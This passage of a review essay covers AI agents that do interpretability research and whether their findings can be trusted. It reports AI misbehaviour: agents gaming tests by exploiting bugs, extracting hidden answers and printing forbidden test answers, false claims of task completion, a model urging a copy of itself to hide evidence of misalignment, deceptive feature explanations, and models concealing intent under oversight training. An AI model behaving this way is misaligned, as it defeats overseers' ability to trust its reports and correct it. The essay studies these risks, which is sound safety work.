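The best evidence for FeatureFinder comes from a small transformer that OpenAI had trained to have few connections. OpenAI's researchers had identified by hand the four first-layer neurons that help it close a quoted string in Python code. FeatureFinder, applied directly to the neurons, found two of the four in under two minutes, compared with about a day of a researcher's time. One of the neurons it missed responds to both single and double quotes. FeatureFinder looks for differences between groups, so it cannot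 detect a neuron that is equally active in all of them. It would also miss a hidden tendency that was active whatever the prompt.

In a safety demonstration, a user asked for features related to explosives. The agent found a direction in Gemma-2 2B and pushed the activations strongly away from it. The model then stopped refusing a dangerous request, but it still refused an unrelated illicit request and answered harmless ones normally. The test was causal and had sensible controls, but it covered only a handful of prompts.

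### Small circuits with known answers

In June, Khan and colleagues introduced an agent called HyVE (for hypothesize, validate, explain) and a benchmark to test it on, AgenticInterpBench. The benchmark has 84 small transformers from an existing collection. Each began as a short program that a compiler turned into a transformer, so the position of every step in the network is known. The collection's developers then retrained the networks to make their weights more like an ordinary model's, while keeping each step in a known component. Khan and colleagues labelled the 163 components (120 MLPs and 43 attention heads).

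One of the transformers computes a running fraction: at each position, the share of tokens so far that are "x". It has two components. An MLP in the first layer checks whether each token is an x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the results up to the current position:

f(t) = (b₁ + b₂ + … + bₜ)/t

where bᵢ is 1 if token i is an x and 0 otherwise. On the input x, a, x, they compute:

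| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | x |
| MLP (indicator) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Attention head (aggregator) | 1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |

HyVE receives five examples of inputs and outputs and the list of components, but no description of the task. It studies one component at a time, observing its activations, proposing a hypothesis, then planning a causal intervention and writing code to run it. If the result refutes the hypothesis, HyVE tries again, up to three times.

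HyVE, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, found that the MLP's output for x was very different from its outputs for other tokens, which were nearly identical to one another. It proposed that the MLP detects x. To test this, it replaced the output for an x with the output for another token, and vice versa. The swaps changed the studied model's answers by 97% and 99% as much as changing the token itself would be expected to.

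The attention head was harder. One agent correctly wrote that it computes the running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends preferentially to the x positions. It attends equally to every position so far. A head that attended only to x would average only ones and output 1, 1, 1. One plan for testing such a hypothesis was to replace the head's output with its average and see how the answers changed. This would show that the model needs the head, but the result would be the same for either attention pattern.

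### What the scores include

After studying all the components, HyVE assigns each one a role from a list of five, describes what it does, and describes the task the whole circuit performs. Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored each component's description as wrong (0), partly right (0.5) or right (1), and the lower of the two scores counted. They judged the task descriptions only as right or wrong. Code success is the share of the agent's code runs that produced no error.

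| Backbone | Role accuracy | Description quality | Task accuracy | Code success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The role accuracies are less impressive than they look because an agent could get most roles right without running any experiments. The most common role, mapper, means that a component transforms each position separately, and it applies to 72 of the 163 components. An agent that always answered "mapper" would score 44%. The agent also knows which components are MLPs and which are attention heads. If it called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, it would be right about 104 components, or 64%. Qwen's 67% is barely above that, and Claude's 79% is moderately better.

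Description quality is a better measure of whether the agent understood a component, and no backbone scored above 0.59 on it. Human raters mostly agreed with the language models' judgments on a sample of 17 components.

Task accuracy partly measures an agent's ability to infer the task from the five examples, which it can sometimes do without looking inside the transformer. Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, running on the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed procedure. It matched HyVE's task accuracy of 77%, but it made a causal intervention in only 15 of the 31 cases, and in four it never loaded the transformer. A correct description of what a circuit does is therefore weak evidence that the agent understands the circuit's mechanism.

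### Why validation fails more often than guessing

A hypothesis only has to fit results the agent already has. Testing it takes three steps, and a mistake in any of them invalidates the test. The agent has to think of an intervention whose result would differ if the hypothesis were wrong, write code to carry it out, and interpret the output correctly.

Human raters judged that, across the 17 sampled components, the observations fully supported 16 of the hypotheses from each of the three proprietary backbones. The plans for testing these hypotheses were weaker, averaging 1.71 out of 2 for GPT-5.4, 1.41 for Gemini and 1.24 for Claude. The raters often disagreed about the plans, so the differences between backbones are approximate. Nearly half of GPT-5.4's attempts to run code failed, despite its better plans. Claude almost always ran its code successfully, but its plans tested less. The most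 common errors were ordinary programming mistakes, such as mixing up an array's dimensions or forgetting the extra token at the start of each input.

However, a hypothesis can fit the observations and still be false. The low scores for description quality suggest that many of the supported hypotheses were wrong or incomplete, so forming good hypotheses also remained a problem. The ratings do show that all the agents except Qwen rarely made claims their observations did not support.

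Validation also changed the final answers less than one might expect. When Khan and colleagues removed it, task accuracy fell by 14 percentage points with Gemini and 10 with Claude, but by only 3 with GPT-5.4 and 1 with Qwen. Description quality fell by at most 0.07. A test does little to correct errors if it doesn't run or if nearly any hypothesis would pass it. Khan and colleagues argue that validation is still necessary, because an untested description is only a guess, even if it is correct.

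### Adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a circuit for adding three numbers, as in "A+B+C=", in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary model. Other researchers had reported this circuit in a paper that came out after the backbones' training data ended. HyVE received ten components. Five are attention heads that carry the three numbers to the last position, where the model produces the answer, and one is an MLP that contributes to the calculation. The other four were decoys that seem to point to the answer under the logit lens, but removing any one of them has almost no effect.

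| Backbone | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini had written the best descriptions on the small circuits but was by far the worst here. It often treated a signal in the logit lens as proof that a component mattered. The small circuits had no decoys of this kind, so testing on them did not reveal this weakness.

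Claude's work on one of the heads is probably the best example of validation in the study. The head attends mostly to C, so Claude first guessed that it was the main head carrying C to the last position. But removing it alone did not lower the model's accuracy. An agent that stopped there would have concluded that the head does nothing. Claude instead guessed that it was a backup, and removed it together with two other heads that carry C. In the researchers' own measurements, accuracy falls from 100% to 75% without the first of those two heads, to 41% without both, and to 12% without all three.

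This result is encouraging, but it comes from one circuit with ten components. Khan and colleagues also made the reference labels themselves by running experiments on the model, so they are less certain than the labels for the small circuits.

### Searching a dictionary for a concept

*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026; a different Tan from the one behind MechEvalAgent) tests whether agents can find the right component, rather than explain one they are given. In each of the 20 tasks, the agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese or tax filing, and must find the one feature that best represents it among the 131,072 in an SAE dictionary for one layer of the chat model Gemma-2-9B-IT. The agent writes up to 64 texts at a time, and the system returns either the most active features or the activations of any features the agent asks about.

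A good feature search requires texts that differ in only one respect. When Claude Opus 5 searched for a cat feature, it found one with an activation of 33 on a sentence about a pet cat. It then tested the feature on "Copycat killer", where the activation was 44, and "Catalytic converter", where it was 25. The feature was responding to the letters "cat", so Opus rejected it and found one for the animal.

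Tan and colleagues compared each submitted feature with one that experts had chosen, using three scores:

- *Rank* = 100 × 2rₑ/(r + rₑ), where r and rₑ are the average positions of the agent's and the experts' features when all the features are ordered by activation on texts about the concept. A score of 100 means equally prominent.
- *Activation* = 100 × (2A − 1), or 0 if that is negative, where A is the probability that a text about the concept activates the feature more than a control text does.
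- *Steering* measures how much of the concept appears in Gemma's answers when the evaluator steers it with the feature, compared with no steering or a random direction. GPT-4o judges the answers.

Ten agents tried each task three times. These are the average scores of the experts' features and six of the agents:

| | Rank | Activation | Steering | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 100.0 | 98.9 | 57.8 | 85.6 |
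| Kimi K3 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 | 65.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 | 65.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5 | 92.0 | 29.7 | 65.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 | 62.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 | 50.3 |

The agents were nearly as good as the experts at finding features that respond to the right texts, but their features had only about half as much effect on what Gemma wrote. Tan and colleagues conclude that agents lag in causal validation. But the agents could only measure activations during the search and could not try steering, so the score does not show whether they would have tested causes if they had been able to. The lack of a steering tool probably doesn't fully explain the gap, because the researchers seem to have chosen most of the expert features by activation as well.

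The experts also had an advantage because the researchers used the evaluation texts to choose the expert features, while the agents never saw those texts. Even so, the expert feature did not always score highest. For property listings, its steering score was 39, while two features that agents chose scored 90 and 94. But those two features left 33% and 53% of Gemma's answers broken or badly repetitive, which the steering score does not take into account.

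### Good experiments, misread results

Some of the worst results came from agents that had run the right experiment. In one search for a Portuguese feature, Claude Opus 5 wrote the same passage in Portuguese, Spanish and English. The feature it submitted activated at 3.8 on the Portuguese and 4.5 on the English. That feature scored 14 overall, and adding it to Gemma's activations produced no Portuguese. On the same task, Kimi K3 found the experts' feature, which activated at 26.3 on Portuguese, 1.8 on Spanish and 0 on English.

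GLM-5.2 made a similar mistake when it looked for a feature for patients' symptoms. It sensibly tested its chosen feature on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The feature had an activation of 70, which GLM called negligible in its report. The feature seems to represent the format of a patient record. When the evaluator steered Gemma with it and asked Gemma to introduce itself, Gemma claimed to be a 32-year-old man with high blood pressure and diabetes.

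GPT-5.6 Sol's result in Portuguese shows how much the overall score depends on what one wants from a feature. Its feature separated Portuguese from the controls perfectly and steered Gemma slightly better than the experts' one (89 against 85). But it was only weakly active, with an average position of 643 in the dictionary against 13 for the experts' feature. That gives a Rank score of

100 × 2 × 13/(643 + 13) ≈ 4

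and brought the overall score down to 64. For someone who wanted to make Gemma write Portuguese, Sol had found the better feature.

Agents that searched more did not reliably score higher. Opus 5 tested an average of 80 features per task and Kimi tested 32, but their overall scores were almost the same. Sol wrote the most texts, about 115 per task, and came seventh.

### How far this is from a frontier model

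The largest subject model in these studies has 9 billion parameters, so a trillion-parameter model would be about 110 times larger. Even in Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 attention heads and 32 MLPs, HyVE explained only ten components for one kind of sum.

In the benchmarks, people had already located the circuit or trained the dictionary and named the concept, and they knew what a good answer would look like. Someone studying a new frontier model would have a larger model to explain and would start without most of this. Bissell and colleagues at Goodfire had used agents for more open-ended interpretability experiments in 2025 and published practical lessons about the workflow in *You and Your Research Agent*. As Khan and colleagues note, that work did not address the automated explanation of circuits.

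The backbones were also far more capable than the models they studied. Claude Opus 5 can easily recognise any concept that Gemma-2-9B is likely to have. An agent studying a frontier model would be studying a model about as capable as itself, which none of these studies tested.

The agents are improving, though. OpenAI and Anthropic released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, and none of these tests included either model. Programming errors like those that held back GPT-5.4 should be among the easiest problems for a stronger model to avoid. Tan and colleagues found that agents ranked in a similar order on the benchmark and on a general index of AI capability, with a rank correlation of 0.8, so newer models will probably score higher. It is hard to guess how much higher, because Opus 5's average of 65.4 exceeded the older Opus 4.8's 62.6 by less than the typical variation between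 Opus 4.8's runs.

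## 2025 to 2026: reasons to distrust findings made by AI systems

Outside a benchmark, people have to decide without an answer key whether to believe an agent's report. The usual safeguard is to have a second AI system check the first, as when GPT-5 judged circuit descriptions that Claude had written. This helps only if the second system detects what the first one missed.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

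*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with four options, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. When one model's answers were used to grade the others, models weaker than the grader scored too high because mistakes they shared with it were marked as correct.

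*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also reports that AI systems' mistakes are becoming more alike. It explains that this is dangerous because people will rely more on AI systems to find models' mistakes as those mistakes get harder to spot.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimated how much a panel of judges is worth. If ρ is the average correlation between the judges' errors, n judges provide about as much evidence as

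n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Their main panel had ten judges, made from five open models with two prompts each, and ρ was 0.21. The ten judges therefore counted for about 3.5. Adding more of the same kind would hardly help, since by this formula even an unlimited number would count for fewer than five.

The frontier models were more accurate but less independent. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time on one dataset, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain this correlation, which barely changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how difficult each question was for the open models.

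Suppose two judges check explanations of features, and each wrongly accepts 10% of the false ones. If their errors were independent, 1% of the false explanations would get past both. With a correlation of 0.56, the share is

0.1² + 0.56 × 0.1 × 0.9 ≈ 0.06

or 6%. The second judge still helps, but much less than one would expect. The real figure for interpretability could be higher or lower, because these experiments used exam questions and pairs of chatbot answers.

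One response is to mix different kinds of judge. When Hossain and colleagues added five open models to a panel of six frontier models, its effective size doubled from 1.9 to 3.8. But the panel of GPT, Claude and Grok was still slightly more accurate by majority vote (93.3% against 91.5%), so a more independent panel is not always more accurate. Hossain and colleagues also recommend using about 100 examples with trusted answers to find the mistakes that judges share, because the average correlation can hide them. When they altered the answer key so that a biased group of judges was wrong together, the correlation across the whole panel fell from 0.22 to 0.07, which made the panel look more independent even though its verdicts had got worse.

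Changing the type of system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a specialised judge called Jev. Some of these may not be true errors, since the human raters who supplied the reference answers disagreed with one another.

A causal intervention tests an explanation better than another opinion does. If an explanation implies that suppressing certain neurons will stop a model from answering "Austin", anyone can suppress them and check the answer. An AI judge's blind spots can still affect the choice of experiment and the interpretation of the result, but not the result itself.

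### Agents that pursue the score

An agent can also raise its score without doing the work the score is supposed to measure. In June, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of software task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent setup, by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using forbidden strategies. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate depended on how METR counted such attempts:

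| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR did not consider any of these estimates robust. The highest is more than 20 times the lowest, even though the tasks had definite answers and METR was looking for cheating. An interpretability score is usually a less direct measure of success than a working program, and Steinhardt already suspected that Transluce's neuron explainer had learned to write to suit its scorer.

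There is a clear case of this in a neighbouring field. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to invent models that predict a number from a table of data, such as a house price from its size and location. These are small statistical models, not neural networks like Claude. Each agent repeatedly rewrote a model's code and received two scores after each change. One measured how well the model predicted on 65 datasets. For the other, a language model read a printed description of the fitted model and answered questions about it.

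For example, the researchers might fit a model to data in which y is about 3x₀ + 2x₁. The printed description would be an equation with roughly these coefficients. The reader might then have to work out what the model predicts for x₀ = 2 and x₁ = 0, and would pass with an answer of about 6. The agents could see 43 of the 200 such tests while they worked.

Some of the agents' models passed a far larger share of these 43 visible tests than of the 157 hidden ones. Singh and colleagues inspected them and found that many printed the answers to the visible tests as part of their descriptions, which the agents' instructions had forbidden. This was most prominent with OpenAI's Codex on its highest effort setting. Most of the other models did about as well on the hidden tests as one would expect.

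Hidden tests are a good safeguard against cheating where researchers can write questions with known answers. For a frontier model, researchers could check whether the agent's explanation predicts the model's replies to prompts the agent has not seen. METR also notes that the wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so some cheating may be fairly easy to prevent.

A less obvious kind of error could survive such fixes. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, argue that agents can produce convincing but wrong safety research without intending to deceive. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice. Suppose reviewers can recognise 90 of every 100 errors, and training eliminates all 90. The agent then makes a tenth as many errors, but reviewers can't recognise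 any of those that remain.

Current models already show the general problem. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' own tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed a task in 29% of samples. People can catch these failures because they know the tasks are impossible, but they have no such knowledge to rely on when an agent reports that it has explained a circuit.

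### Reports that are false on purpose

An investigator might also know the right answer and report a different one. *Deceptive Automated Interpretability* (Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín, 2025) found that language models writing explanations of SAE features could mislead a model overseeing them.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith analyses how far people could trust AI systems to do safety research. He distinguishes between judging a piece of work directly and judging the process that produced it. Someone who can't follow a string theory textbook may still trust it because of who wrote and reviewed it. Most evaluation combines the two. In his example, a manager reviewing an employee's code may catch innocent bugs but miss deliberately hidden ones. The review is still good enough if the manager has other reasons to think the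 employee isn't hiding any.

People often have such reasons with a human colleague, but much less often with an AI system. They then have to rely more on judging the work itself, and Carlsmith thinks that how well they can do this depends on the kind of research:

- In some work, success means improving a number, such as a model's error in predicting text.
- In normal science, researchers have to interpret results, but experiments and mathematics limit what they can plausibly claim.
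- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, people can only think and argue.

Carlsmith counts interpretability as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating it. His example is Anthropic's circuit tracing, in which researchers changed features to test their causal account. Experiments on neural networks are also fast, and researchers can observe and alter the whole system, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. He is more worried about conceptual work, including arguments that combine many results into a conclusion that a model is safe.

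In automated interpretability, the claim that a group of neurons represents Texas is easy to test. The claim that a model is safe to release because agents searched it and found no sign of deception is harder to test, because it depends on how much they searched, how good their tools were and what they would have missed. Carlsmith's optimism applies much better to the first kind of claim.

A reader who commented on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* argued that alignment research may be harder to automate than capabilities research, however much effort people put into it. Developers can ultimately measure progress in capabilities by things like revenue, but they can assess alignment only through fallible human judgement. They can also recover more easily from failures in capabilities research. This argument is a strong objection to relying on AI systems for a final safety verdict,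 but a weaker one against a single causal finding, which does not rest on judgement alone.

Carlsmith then considers scheming, by which he means an AI system working against its overseers to gain power. Reviewers would need higher standards, because science has rarely had to withstand sustained sabotage from its own researchers. A scheming system could also withhold good work. Checking its reports would not reveal what it left out, so its report that an audit found nothing would be especially hard to trust.

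He sees three ways automation could still work. The AI systems might not scheme, perhaps because this kind of research doesn't require a system with long-term goals of its own. People might detect scheming and prevent it. Or they might get useful work even from a scheming system by checking its output strictly enough, though he finds this option scary and would accept it only temporarily.

In 2025, Carlsmith thought it quite unlikely that the models of the time were scheming. METR's 2026 post gives some reason for concern, since OpenAI had shared incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. But METR found it reassuring that this behaviour was overt and that OpenAI had detected and reported it. OpenAI reviewed the post before publication, though METR says it changed no conclusions as a result.

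### How much a spot check can find

People who cannot check everything usually check a sample. Suppose an agent has explained 100,000 features, 20 of the explanations are false, and people check 200 at random. The chance that they catch at least one false explanation is

1 − (1 − 20/100,000)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.04

or about 4%, even if they recognise every false explanation they see. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 13,900. At five minutes each, that would take nearly 1,160 hours.

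The 200 checks are still useful for finding common errors. If 1.5% of the explanations were false, a sample of this size would include at least one false one 95% of the time. But 1.5% of 100,000 is 1,500, so there could be many false explanations even if the sample contains none. The sample also provides almost no evidence about any particular handful of explanations, such as those for features involved in deceiving users, and a safety decision may depend on those.

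Targeted checks do better when people have some idea where to look. Suppose a quick test picks out 1,000 suspicious explanations, and 15 of the 20 false ones are among them. If people check 200 of the 1,000 at random, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.8¹⁵ ≈ 0.96

The improvement comes entirely from the quick test. If false explanations were no more common among the 1,000 than elsewhere, the chance would still be only about 4%. People can also select explanations by importance, and check every one that a release decision depends on. This won't find errors in the other explanations, but those may matter less.

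Causal tests do better when an explanation predicts a specific change in the subject model's output. A program can run them on all 100,000 features, so finding an error no longer depends on which features are sampled. They can still fail to catch an explanation that is right about the tested prompts but wrong about others. They are most convincing when someone other than the investigator chooses the prompts and runs the test.

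Planted answers can be used to measure how good the checkers are. If people deliberately add 50 false explanations and the checkers catch 45, the checkers probably catch about 90% of similar errors. Carlsmith suggests planting mistakes in philosophical arguments to see whether AI assistance helps people find them. Bowkis and colleagues propose a contest in which one team has an AI system hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team searches for them with agents' help.

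But people may not think to plant the errors that matter. Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to make mistakes that a person would not. They give the example of an agent that names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model that it is being tested. A reviewer might read the whole experiment carefully and not think to check the file's name.

### Training a model against its overseer

Even an honest and accurate overseer may become less reliable when developers use it in training. Suppose it flags deceptive answers, and the developers penalise the subject model for each one. The model can avoid the penalty by no longer deceiving people, or by deceiving them in a way the overseer does not recognise. Both earn the same reward, so the training does not favour honesty over undetected deception.

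Carlsmith cites a 2025 experiment in which Baker and colleagues penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model stopped expressing them but kept cheating. METR praised OpenAI for not training GPT-5.6 Sol against its written reasoning, because such training can hide misbehaviour. METR also said it might be more concerned if future models appeared to misbehave much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection.

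In the comments on Steinhardt's essay from January 2026, one commenter thought it was a bad idea to train a model directly against unwanted concepts that a Predictive Concept Decoder finds in its activations. The commenter thought it might be acceptable to train against behaviours that investigator models find, or to use Docent to find flaws in the training tasks and then fix them. Steinhardt mostly agreed. He also doubted that rewarding and penalising a model's outputs is the right way to align it in the long run, and preferred to understand which training data causes a behaviour.

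This is probably the best reply to the fourth doubt. If an overseer finds that a model cheats because some of its coding tasks reward cheating, developers can fix the tasks without putting the overseer's verdict into the reward. The model then has no direct incentive to change how it appears to the overseer. But the commenter expected that developers would not always be able to trace a behaviour to its source, even with much better tools.

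In reply to the commenter's worry about deceptive subject models, Steinhardt also considered whether overseers might scheme. He thought overseers could be much smaller than frontier models, which would make them less likely to have strange emergent properties.

Using a small overseer addresses the worry about deliberate misreporting better than the worry about training. A small overseer may be easier to trust, but it may also be easier for a much more capable subject model to fool. IAIFI, a US institute for AI and physics, summarises a study that tested AI oversight in four games. Only debate looked workable, while auditing code and detecting deception in a social game were much harder to make safe. The results depend on the models and games, but they suggest that a small overseer will be enough for some tasks and not for others. Many current interpretability agents also run on frontier models,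 so they lack the advantage of small size.

Steinhardt asked whether the commenter was worried that the subject model would notice the overseer and behave differently. The commenter had a more general concern that a subject model could learn to deceive an overseer as it becomes more capable, even if the overseer is superhuman at grading its outputs. Using overseers only for audits would give the subject model less opportunity to learn what they look for, but the commenter thought this would make overseers less useful, because developers couldn't use them to improve the model.

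Steinhardt suggested breaking complex claims into checkable parts. Bowkis and colleagues argue that this may not be enough, because some of the smaller questions will still require judgement and experts may disagree about them. One example is how relevant an experiment on a deliberately flawed model is to an ordinary one. Breaking up the problem still helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole.

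The other reason is that the findings may depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that the next model is not scheming. Suppose each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors were independent, the chance that all ten were wrong would be one in ten billion. If all ten rest on the same assumption, which has a 10% chance of being false and invalidating them all, the chance is one in ten. A reviewer who checked every paper carefully but overlooked the shared assumption could still be far too confident in the conclusion.

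### Who ends up understanding?

People may be unable to use even an accurate explanation. Singh and colleagues designed their statistical models for language models to read, because they expect agents to do most data analysis eventually. On BLADE, a benchmark of 13 datasets with a research question about each, agents that could use these statistical models scored higher than agents with standard tools. The improvement ranged from 8% for Codex to 73% for GitHub's Copilot running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o scored each agent's analysis by comparing it with one by human experts.

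Many of the new models would probably be easy for people to read too, since their descriptions are often short equations or small decision trees. But Singh and colleagues concede that it is unclear how well their score measures what people can understand. A readable description can also be incomplete. HingeEBM, one of their best models, prints a simple linear equation but makes its predictions with a more precise model underneath. The equation gives an agent a quick summary of what matters, but a person could mistake it for the model's real calculation.

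The same thing could happen with explanations of neural networks. If one agent writes them and another grades them, the process doesn't require that a person can follow them. Steinhardt's proposed test of what people learn would add this requirement. Bowkis and colleagues expect that some safety arguments about very advanced systems may eventually use concepts that people can't understand.

This may not matter much for a narrow question that people can settle with one experiment, but a decision to release a model could rest on thousands of findings. If nobody could follow the argument connecting those findings, people would have to trust the process that produced the argument. In Carlsmith's terms, that means having good evidence that the AI systems involved were trying to get the answer right.

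## October to December 2026: claims about trillion-parameter models and new priorities at the laboratories

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire published *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, an essay which claims that most neurons have one main job, even in models with trillions of parameters. Cammarata had worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to explain GPT-2's neurons, and he argued that neurons are much easier to understand than that attempt had suggested. If he is right, AI systems could work on the parts a network already has, without first training a dictionary of features. But within two months, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it was moving away from trying to take whole models apart.

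### The neuron for cats and cars

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model that Google built in 2014. The neuron activates on cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and in a 2020 paper he and his co-authors presented it as a clear example of a neuron that mixes unrelated concepts. When he looked at the same images again for something they might all have in common, he saw a V shape. According to *AI models may not be so opaque after all* in the Hindustan Times, the neuron also activates on foxes' faces and pool tables, but not on a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* adds that Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as their common feature.

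The usual explanation for such neurons is superposition, the idea that unrelated concepts have to share neurons. Cammarata helped popularise this idea but now thinks it explains little of what researchers saw. He attributes most of the remaining confusion to what he calls recursive generalisation, in which a neuron learns one pattern and then comes to detect related ones too. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would probably conclude that the neuron responds to unrelated things.

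Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the essay at length in his newsletter, thezvi, and includes a harder case from a frontier language model. One neuron activated mostly on "pr", but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, an encoding that looks like random letters and digits. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, until he decoded the addresses, translated the Bengali and found "pr" in both. A person could easily give up on this neuron, but a language model that can read Bengali and Base64 might identify the connection at once.

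### What the audits counted

Cammarata audited the neurons of Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, treating the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation as separate *neuron poles*. In preliminary audits, he estimated that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4%. He reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and promises more detail in a companion paper.

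Many readers compared the 90% with the result from 2023, when Cammarata and his colleagues at OpenAI had managed to interpret only 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons. Mowshowitz objects that this is not an apples-to-apples comparison. The Hindustan Times reports a fairer one, in which Cammarata went back to GPT-2 XL with modern AI tools:

| | GPT-2 XL, 2023 | GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Qwen3-32B, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
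| Share counted as understood | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |
| What the researchers counted | Neurons | Neurons | Poles |
| How many they examined | All 307,200 | A random sample of 500 | A preliminary audit |
| Standard | GPT-4's explanation predicted activations with a correlation above 0.7 | One main meaning | One main job, with small offshoots allowed |

So at most 20 of the 88 percentage points come from moving to a newer model. The rest come from better tools and a different standard, both applied to the same network, and their effects are hard to separate. A neuron with one main meaning can still fail the 2023 test if its description is too vague or if it has many weak activations that do not fit the description. The small sample matters much less, since the margin of error with 500 neurons is only about four percentage points.

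Counting poles also makes the result look slightly better than counting neurons would. If a neuron's two poles were independent, 0.9², or 81%, of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and many of these neurons would have two different jobs.

### Finding a connection that isn't there

People are good at finding what a list of examples has in common, and language models are probably better. In *The Beauty of Something Grown*, from his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Dean W. Ball, who works at OpenAI, invents a neuron that responds to red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, among other things. The items seem unrelated, but Italy produces all of them.

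Ball uses the example to explain why a neuron might make sense on the model's own terms. But it also shows how an audit could go wrong, because a well-informed language model could find some link between almost any eight things. One way to measure this would be to mix examples from several different neurons and see how often the auditors still report one main job. If they do so for a share f of these mixtures, and always recognise neurons that really have one job, then the true share is

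t = (0.9 − f) / (1 − f)

The true share would be about 88% if f were 0.2, which would hardly change the result, but only 50% if f were 0.8. A randomised copy of Qwen, like the random networks Heap and colleagues used, would be another useful control.

An auditor can also test a proposed label on new examples. If the label "V shapes" is right, the neuron should respond to the nose of a bullet train and not to round objects, and Head Topics reports that round shapes do inhibit it. If "Made in Italy" is right, there should be a response to text about parmesan. Interpretability agents can already run many experiments of this kind. MAIA, for example, could have generated pictures of pointed and rounded cars to test the V-shape hypothesis, although it was Cammarata who thought of it. According to Head Topics, he said the idea took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours of studying the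 model.

### Why legible neurons would help automated research

If neurons are legible, researchers don't have to train a sparse autoencoder for each layer and then worry about whether its features are real. Every copy of a model has the same neurons, so different groups could compare their labels directly. This has been a problem with sparse autoencoders. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* recounts that different teams mapped the same model and reported different results.

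Cammarata also argues that understanding compounds, as in a crossword, because each neuron's explanation has to fit those of the neurons around it. An agent that had labelled most of a layer could use those labels to choose between two explanations of the next neuron. This would make findings easier to check, but it could also entrench mistakes, since one wrong label could make several others look right. If one language model wrote all the labels, they might agree because they share its biases.

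His claim that bigger models learn narrower neurons, which are easier to recognise, matters even more for the bet. In 2023, by contrast, OpenAI found that explanation scores fell sharply as the subject model grew. If he is right, describing a single neuron does not get harder as models grow, although the number of neurons and of connections between them still increases.

The cost of describing every neuron is already manageable. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 1.6 million. At the 4.6 cents per neuron that Transluce paid in 2024, describing them all would cost about $75,000. If both poles of every neuron needed several rounds of experiments, the cost would be about $390,000 at the 12 cents per feature estimated for InterpAgent with GPT-5.4. These prices are for other models and probably for less thorough work than Cammarata's, but a large developer could afford even ten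 times as much.

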